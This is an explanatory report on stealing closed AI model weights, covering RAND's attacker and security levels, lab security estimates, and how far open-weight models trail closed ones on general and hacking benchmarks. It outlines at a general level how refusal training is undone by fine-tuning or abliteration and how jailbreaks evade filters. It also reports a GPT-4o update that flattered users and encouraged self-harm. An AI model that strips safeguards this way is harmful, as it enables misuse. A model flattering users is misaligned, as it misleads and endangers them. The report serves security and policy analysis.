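# Near-frontier open-weight models and the value of stealing closed ones

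## What are model weights, and why would anyone steal them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A language model such as Claude, or one of the models behind ChatGPT, has billions of them, and a computer that holds them can turn a question into an answer through many multiplications and additions. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Others keep their models closed, storing the weights on servers they control and giving customers access only through a website or a programming interface. The most capable models are closed, and the best open-weight ones trail them by months.

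Someone who stole a closed model's weights would avoid both the cost of training and the developer's rules on use. Guarding against that theft costs money and slows research, and the cost rises steeply when the expected thief is a foreign intelligence service. Open-weight models make it harder to decide how much protection is worthwhile, because a thief can already get a fairly good model for free.

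### What the numbers hold and what they cost

Training usually starts with random weights. The developer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or a fragment of one) with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say this first long phase, called pretraining, uses trillions of tokens, and they cite evidence that a model acquires most of its core knowledge during it. Shorter rounds of further training, called fine-tuning, then shape the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

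A model's weights are the product of everything its developer spent on computing, data and technique. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them for that reason. The report, which gave this subject much of its vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are now out of date, because the computing used to train leading models has grown roughly fivefold a year, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The cost of one training run also leaves out the experiments that came before it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model and noted that this excluded earlier research, while outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

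To use the weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture and inference code. The architecture specifies how the numbers connect and in what order the computer uses them. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and an attacker might also infer it from the structure of the stolen file. Inference code is the program that runs the model. Such code is public for open-weight models, but adapting it to an unfamiliar architecture takes skilled work.

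The last requirement is hardware. RAND estimated that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes of storage. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen of them just to load. Running a model costs little compared with training it. In 2024, RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

Weights are therefore useful to people who could never have trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast them with algorithmic insights, the techniques a laboratory uses to build its models. A stolen technique can improve every later model its holder trains, but it is useful only to those with the chips, data and engineers to train models, while stolen weights can be used immediately. Such theft has some precedent. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable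 models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### A service, a download and a stolen copy

Developers of closed models add safeguards against misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Some safeguards are built into the weights, chiefly through refusal training, which is fine-tuning that makes the model decline harmful requests. Others run on the developer's servers. Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and monitoring lets staff spot suspicious customers and ban their accounts.

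Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. Some customers get around such measures with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past refusals and filters, but the developer can respond by changing the service. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

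Safeguards on the developer's server do not apply to copies of a model that people download and run themselves. The developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial for the user to disable. The developer also cannot recall the weights. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and the company has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reported that Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies adopting open models for ordinary business that they may have to supply the controls a provider would otherwise handle.

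A copy of the weights keeps the model's refusal training, but whoever holds the copy can remove it. Like the rest of training, refusal training works by adjusting the weights. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely output. This leaves in place most of what the model learned about chemistry or software during pretraining. The holder can reverse the refusal training by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. Another method, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal.

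Neither requires anything like the original training budget. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour, and they mention thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. Several of the experiments they cite used fine-tuning services for closed models, so a closed model has some of the same exposure if its developer sells fine-tuning to customers.

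Developers might get longer-lasting protection by filtering dangerous material out of the training text, because the model then contains less dangerous knowledge to extract if somebody removes its refusals. The evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and another in which the filtering tried on gpt-oss was ineffective.

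A stolen closed model can be misused in the same ways as a downloaded open-weight one. The thief can remove the filters, undo the refusals and run the model without monitoring. The thief may have to obtain the architecture and working code separately, whereas an open release usually includes them. On the other hand, the developer of a closed model has had less reason to prepare it for tampering, and defenders cannot study the thief's copy as they can an open model.

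Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers two sets of measures. Deployment measures limit what customers can do with the model, and security controls protect the weights, which Anthropic calls "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability". Someone who steals the weights can avoid most of the deployment measures.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of getting at a laboratory's weights. The list runs from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. It also includes distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the closed model's answers without access to the weights file. Some tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote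 control of a device.

The report then sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection needed to stop it. The levels are cumulative, so a laboratory at SL3 also has the SL1 and SL2 measures in place.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
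|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, commercial security products, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
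| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the rate of output, encryption of weights even during processing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

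An OC5 operation has a million times the budget of an OC1 attacker, who starts with no prior access or infrastructure. It can also draw on access accumulated over decades, legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and software flaws that the vendor has not yet discovered. A state can use an exploit for such a flaw against many targets, so each additional operation costs much less than developing the exploit.

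SL1 requires a company to buy standard products and configure them properly. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist and partly because a commercial model has to stay online for its customers. It expected that a laboratory would need help from the national security community to reach SL5. The definition of SL5 is also more hedged than that of SL1. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces.

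These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed far more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens.

RAND's experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 116 days to copy out, which gives the defender time to notice. Some experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic has since adopted a version of the idea. The new protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included restrictions on outbound traffic (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic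 Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

### Where the leading laboratories stand

Anthropic has described those protections itself, but on its own scale. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), despite the similar name, differs from RAND's SL3 and covers misuse by customers as well as theft. The available estimates on RAND's scale come from outsiders. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the laboratories' levels are not publicly stated anywhere, and guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies broadly at SL3.

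Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* gives a similar estimate. It relays a Financial Times story, based on two unnamed people, that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately responded. These three estimates are weak evidence because they are rough and may share informants, but they agree that the companies fall short of SL4, the level meant to stop routine operations by state hackers.

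Anthropic seems to consider security above SL3 desirable. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, mentions RAND's SL4. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants the whole industry to do, so the mention of SL4 is not necessarily a promise about its own weights.

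Critics doubt even the claims about current security. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Claude's weights run in ordinary Google, Amazon and Microsoft data centres, where Anthropic probably cannot independently verify who has had physical access to the machines. This is an inference from how Anthropic sells Claude, because its contracts and controls are not public.

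### What a thief compares

RAND left open-weight models out of its study because once a model is public, securing any particular copy of it has no value. The same reasoning applies, though less strongly, to a closed model that is only somewhat better than the public ones.

The marginal value of theft is what stolen weights let a thief do beyond the best available alternative. Suppose a criminal group has 100 programming jobs that it wants a model to do. It can complete none of them without a model, 60 with the best free model, and 75 with a stolen closed model. The theft is worth 15 jobs to the group, because it could have completed the other 60 by downloading the free model and renting some chips. The group has to weigh those 15 jobs against the cost and risk of the break-in. If somebody publishes an open-weight model that completes 75 jobs a few months later, the advantage ends. The size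 of the marginal value, which thieves it applies to, and how long it lasts directly affect how much a laboratory should spend to prevent theft.

The value of stealing a closed model also depends on the task. Moonshot, a Chinese company, acknowledges that its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. But CBS News reports that Moonshot says K3 did better than the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If Moonshot is right, a thief who wanted a model only for that task would gain nothing by stealing either closed model.

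## How far behind closed models are the best open-weight models?

On most broad tests in 2026, the best open-weight model did about as well as the best closed model had done three to six months earlier. On tests whose questions developers cannot see in advance, the lag was about eight to ten months. Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking, partly because they measure it differently.

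### How to compute a lag

Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each covers a narrow skill, so estimates of general capability usually combine many benchmarks into a single score. The non-profit research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models for their users, has a simpler Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks each count for a quarter.

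A plain average of test scores works poorly over several years, because the tests that separated the models of 2024 are too easy for those of 2026. ECI therefore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its usual form, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that took different tests can then be placed on one scale, as long as results from other models link the tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes a second score, the Progress Index, that also uses this method.

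Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, computed lags from the Progress Index. He first traced the closed frontier, the highest score that any publicly available closed model had reached by each date. For each major open-weight model, he then found the first day the closed frontier had matched or beaten its score, and counted the days from then until the open model's weights became public.

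Moonshot, for instance, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, and that gap is its lag at release. The lag grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out. None had by 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. On a chart of scores against time, the gap is the vertical distance between the closed and open frontiers, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

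The score gap and the lag respond to different events. When a closed developer releases a better model, the gap widens immediately, but the lag does not change that day because the open-weight model still matches the same older closed model. If nobody releases anything for a month, the gap stays the same and the lag grows by a month.

The size of a score gap depends on the test. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that OpenAI's o1 led Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Those numbers do not show which gap would take longer to close. A lag is measured in months on any test, so it is easier to compare across benchmarks.

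### Four months or eight points?

On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier so far that year by four months on average, and by 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). These figures seem inconsistent. Epoch AI has separately estimated that the frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take more than six months. The mismatch looks even larger from Epoch AI's comparison of the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

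Part of the explanation is that the frontier stays flat until a developer releases a better model, then jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale, and both measures can be calculated for it on different days from Epoch's scores. The first closed model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, on 18 November 2025.

| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Score gap | The gap as time, at 15 points a year | Lag since Gemini 3 Pro |
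|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 points | 4.9 months | 5.0 months |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 points | 6.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 points | 6.2 months | 6.3 months |

On the day of Kimi's release, the lag and the gap converted into time were the same. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which added more than a month to the gap, while the lag had grown by only three days. By the end of May the lag had grown to match the gap.

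Over many releases, these swings mostly cancel out. A frontier that climbs in steps sits, on average, half a step below the smooth line through its peaks, which makes the score gap smaller. The first model past a given score also comes out, on average, half a release interval after the smooth line reaches that score, which shortens the lag by the same amount. The swings may not cancel within five months, but they are too small to explain most of the mismatch.

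Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up explains most of it. ECI scores are noisy estimates, so Epoch AI checks each comparison by bootstrapping. It randomly draws a new set of benchmark results from the real ones, allowing repeats, recalculates every model's score, and does this many times. If the open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these rounds, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. For each day in its window, Epoch AI finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

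The rule allows a deficit of a few points, and because the frontier advances in steps, those points can change the measured lag by a whole release interval. Suppose that Kimi K2.6 passed the 5% test against Gemini 3 Pro and against GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December 2025, but failed it against GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9 on 5 February 2026. Its lag on 20 April would then be two and a half months, counted from 4 February, instead of five. The score gap would still be 6.1 points.

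Epoch AI also reported that without this allowance, when an open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six. This is close to the 6.4 months that the 8-point gap implies at 15 points a year, and the difference is well within the error on the gap.

The choice between four and six months therefore depends on whether uncertainty is resolved in favor of the open-weight model or the closed one. Epoch AI resolves it in favor of the open-weight model, which is reasonable for estimating when open models might have caught up. The six-month figure fits the score gap better if the question is how much better the closed model is now.

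### Estimates since 2024

The first widely reported estimate was much longer, at about one year. It came from an Epoch AI study that TIME covered in November 2024. The study's example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, about 16 months after the first version of GPT-4, and matched its performance.

Other methods put Llama 3.1 405B much closer to the closed models. Raschka puts it only 71 days behind at release. Epoch AI wrote in October 2025 that it had rated on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The 16-month figure measures how long it took any open model to reach GPT-4's level. Llama went well past that level, to roughly where closed models had been two months earlier. Both figures can be right, but the 71-day one describes where Llama stood in July 2024.

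In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag using ECI scores going back to January 2023. For each score level, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach that level, then averaged these times. The average was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI reported in its headline as about three. The average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). Epoch AI treated differences within the noise as a match, so it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

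| Date | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | Time open models took to reach the level of earlier closed ones | About one year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average over ECI score levels since January 2023 | About 3 months (3.5), or 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average over each day from January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the strict rule), or 8 points |
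| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Look-back on the Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December. Amazon Ergo: 175 days at release |

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend, because the two averages cover very different periods and the second is well within the error range of the first. Raschka's estimates are also lower than a daily average would be, because they measure the lag when each open-weight model is released, before the lag starts to grow again.

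Other estimates from 2026 fall in a similar range. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September that Chinese models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for narrower skills, with open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months behind in hacking.

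The lag is longer if only American open-weight models count. The best of them, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 and matched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 175 days earlier. That put Ergo about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Anyone can download either model, so Kimi's shorter lag is the relevant one for a thief choosing between stealing and downloading.

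### Tuning to public benchmarks

All of these estimates depend on test results that developers have good reason to improve. When a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training text. Developers can also easily build training exercises that closely mimic the test, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their composite put Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it.

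Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks than closed developers do. It cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private. If so, its four-month estimate of the lag is too low.

One of the private benchmarks is WeirdML, which asks models to write programs for 19 unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported its results in about August 2025 for models going back to June 2023. Open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level, with Llama 3.1 405B. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, followed four months later but did not match o1-preview on WeirdML. An improved DeepSeek-R1 and three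 other Chinese model families also fell short, and no open-weight model had matched o1-preview eleven months after its release.

Score levels that no open model has matched yet complicate any average lag, because their final lags are unknown. Leaving them out makes the average look shorter, while counting them only up to today makes recent lags look shorter than they will turn out to be. In 2026, the people who run WeirdML got around this in a comparison of 17 benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each level. They assigned that lag to the date the open model crossed. Unmatched levels are left out until an open model reaches them, but this was also true at every past date, so the latest figures can be compared with earlier ones.

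The estimated lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and roughly eight to ten months on the eight private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the lag by almost a factor of two. The public estimate agrees with the four to six months from Epoch AI's index, which suggests that the index also understates the lag.

The factor of two is uncertain. It rests on about 110 data points, and Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about which to keep, although people checked them and overruled several. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so part of the difference could come from the kind of task rather than from privacy. Two private benchmarks may also have favoured closed models. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles had to send their semi-private questions through the closed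 developers' own services to test those models. If that helped closed models reach high scores earlier, it made the lag on private benchmarks look longer.

On the other hand, a private benchmark can still resemble the exercises that developers train on. Closed developers also have more business customers, so they get more feedback from real work. The people who run WeirdML suspect that the lag is even longer in everyday use than on private benchmarks, though they say this is speculation.

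Artificial Analysis (2026) also added private test sets to its Intelligence Index in September 2026 and gave them more weight "to prevent gaming". Two months later, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the company had rebuilt the index so that laboratories could not train on most of it. The score gap on the index was 6 points in late April, when Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). By 17 July it had fallen to 3, with Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Fable 5 at 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late November it was 18, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

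The index changed at the same time as the models, so this does not show that the gap widened sixfold in four months. The new gap is what one would expect if open models had been gaining more from public questions than closed ones. But it could also reflect stronger closed models, or new tests of skills that Chinese models happen to be weak in, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

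### Other errors and their direction

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get its best performance. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 when it answered directly and 142.4 with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning first. That 4.4-point difference is more than half the average gap between open and closed models. Testing an open-weight model with poor settings makes the lag look longer than it is, while testing a closed model with poor settings makes the lag look shorter. Cloutier and colleagues tried to limit the problem by running open models with their developers' recommended settings and the software in use when the models were released.

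Most benchmarks also leave out the software that developers build around their models. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests, yet users had a better experience with Opus because Anthropic had put more work into the software that lets it act on a computer. Such software favours closed models in practice, so leaving it out probably makes the lag look shorter. How much of this advantage a thief would gain depends on whether they also have the software.

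Open-weight models can also suffer from poor hosting. Testers with private questions may not want to send them to a Chinese developer's own service, so they may pay another company that promises not to keep the data. The people who run WeirdML say that they, Epoch AI and METR (which measures how long a task AI models can complete) all do this for private tests. The hosting companies sometimes run the models with bugs that slightly lower their scores. This would make the lag look longer, mostly on private benchmarks, so it could explain some of the difference between public and private results.

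Luck also makes the lag look longer, because the first model to cross a score level has often scored above its true level by chance. A model with a true score of 48% and a standard error of two points will score above 50% about one time in six. If testers run six such closed models and one such open model, at least one closed model will cross 50% about 65% of the time, but the open model will do so only about one time in six. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models tend to cross each level a little early. Luck affects ECI less because each score draws on many benchmarks.

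Missing models can make the estimated gap too large or too small. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough benchmarks cover it. In October 2025, it warned that the current gap probably looked too large because Epoch AI lacked results for gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. Its May 2026 data also had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April. That omission probably had little effect on the estimate, because Artificial Analysis rated DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly below Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI included.

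Leaving out unreleased closed models is the larger omission, and it makes the lag look shorter. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that labs may reach a score privately long before the public sees it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. They use these delays to argue that waiting for safety testing is not new, so it cannot explain why open models now catch up faster.

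An intruder who can reach a laboratory's servers could take a finished model before its release, so a stolen model's lead over open-weight models can exceed the public lag. If the public lag is four months and the laboratory has held its best model for another 114 days, the stolen model is nearly eight months ahead of anything that can be downloaded. Open developers also hold finished models before release, but these don't narrow the gap because the thief can't download them until they are published.

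### Is the lag shrinking?

The strongest evidence that the gap has shrunk comes from the Intelligence Index before it was rebuilt. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models on that version of the index and found that 23 set a new open record. DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind the closed model it matched. By June 2026, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had been 2.2 months behind.

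A line drawn through such data slopes down to zero. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended it to find when the lag would disappear, which gave the date in the title. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index. That is a different index from the same company, so it doesn't test the prediction exactly, but 93 days is far enough from zero to show that a straight line was a poor guide to the following six months.

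The index may have produced some of the earlier fall in the gap. When closed models near full marks on a test, they can't extend their lead on it, but open models can still catch up. A weighted average of such tests then shows the gap narrowing even if the difference in ability hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026 because models had saturated it. Item response theory handles saturation better because it gives less weight to easy tests when ranking strong models. When *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart with ECI, which uses this method, the result differed noticeably, and its author suspected that the original chart collapsed at the end because it lacked such a correction. One reader replied that Epoch AI's own estimate was close to the Intelligence Index figure. The two were close in mid-2026, but they had reached that level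 by different paths.

Cloutier and colleagues think that the lag moves in cycles. A closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out how it was done and close the gap. The researchers chose different benchmarks for each of three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

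Three eras are a small sample, and six months is well over half of 8.5 months. The measure also leaves out what closed developers did in the meantime. When Kimi K2.6 was released in April 2026, it beat Claude Opus 4.5 on ECI, but by then the closed frontier was 6 points higher. Closed developers have also been releasing models faster, averaging one every 51 days in the third era, compared with one every 120 days in the second. Open models took a little over two closed-model releases to catch up in the reasoning era and about three in the current one.

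The lag on private benchmarks appears to have grown. The 17-benchmark comparison found that it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had lengthened since. The lag on public benchmarks was shorter but followed the same pattern. The two groups share no tests, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real. The growth also fits WeirdML's results as of August 2025, but these are not independent support because WeirdML is one of the private benchmarks.

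The lag on ECI is best described as steady, at three to four months with Epoch AI's allowance for noise. Raschka's figures for individual models at release also show no clear trend. The lag fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024.

Short-term news is an even poorer guide to the gap. In early November 2026, PYMNTS reported that the gap had narrowed again, just after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Later that month, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing how far the same model trailed Claude Fable 5.2. The nine-month figure is a forecast that assumes tighter limits on renting advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers. The lag would have grown over those weeks anyway, because it grows every day until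 the next open release.

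## Is the gap wider for hacking ability?

On hacking tests, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. That lag is roughly the same as in general ability, and shorter than in 2025. But closed models were further ahead in ability than the lag suggests, because they improved abruptly at hacking in April 2026. The biggest jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that did about as well as Mythos Preview on some of the hardest tests.

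### What the tests involve

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or input that uses it, for instance to read private files or take over the machine. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills because a model can improve a lot at one and little at the other.

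The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. CyberGym uses 1,507 vulnerabilities previously found in real software. The model receives a description of each flaw and must write something that crashes the program. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is more demanding. It covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for 16 levels of control over the program. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code.

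Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that test whole attacks. The model has to complete a long chain of steps, each depending on the ones before. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected company's network.

American and British government testers run closed models on these exercises without the filters used in the public versions, to see the most the models can do. A stolen model would also lack those filters, so the results are a better guide to its abilities than tests of the public version would be.

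### The British estimate

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and the best model on its tests has always been closed. It published its first analysis of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April. It matched each to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases, so the lags show how far behind each open model was when it came out.

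Most of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as breaking encryption or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI took them from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with older ones. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, and 19 suit people with three to ten. The other eight need more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

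GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also ran all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

The lag was longer on the ranges. AISI gave most detail on one called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models when new, so DeepSeek's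 lag on this test was more than seven months.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. A model that is better at office work could keep track of the plan without knowing any more about hacking.

AISI compares its estimate of four to seven months with a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The older figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing is due to the choice of models. AISI also expects that it slightly underestimated the open-weight models in 2026, and so overstated their lag, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

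The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

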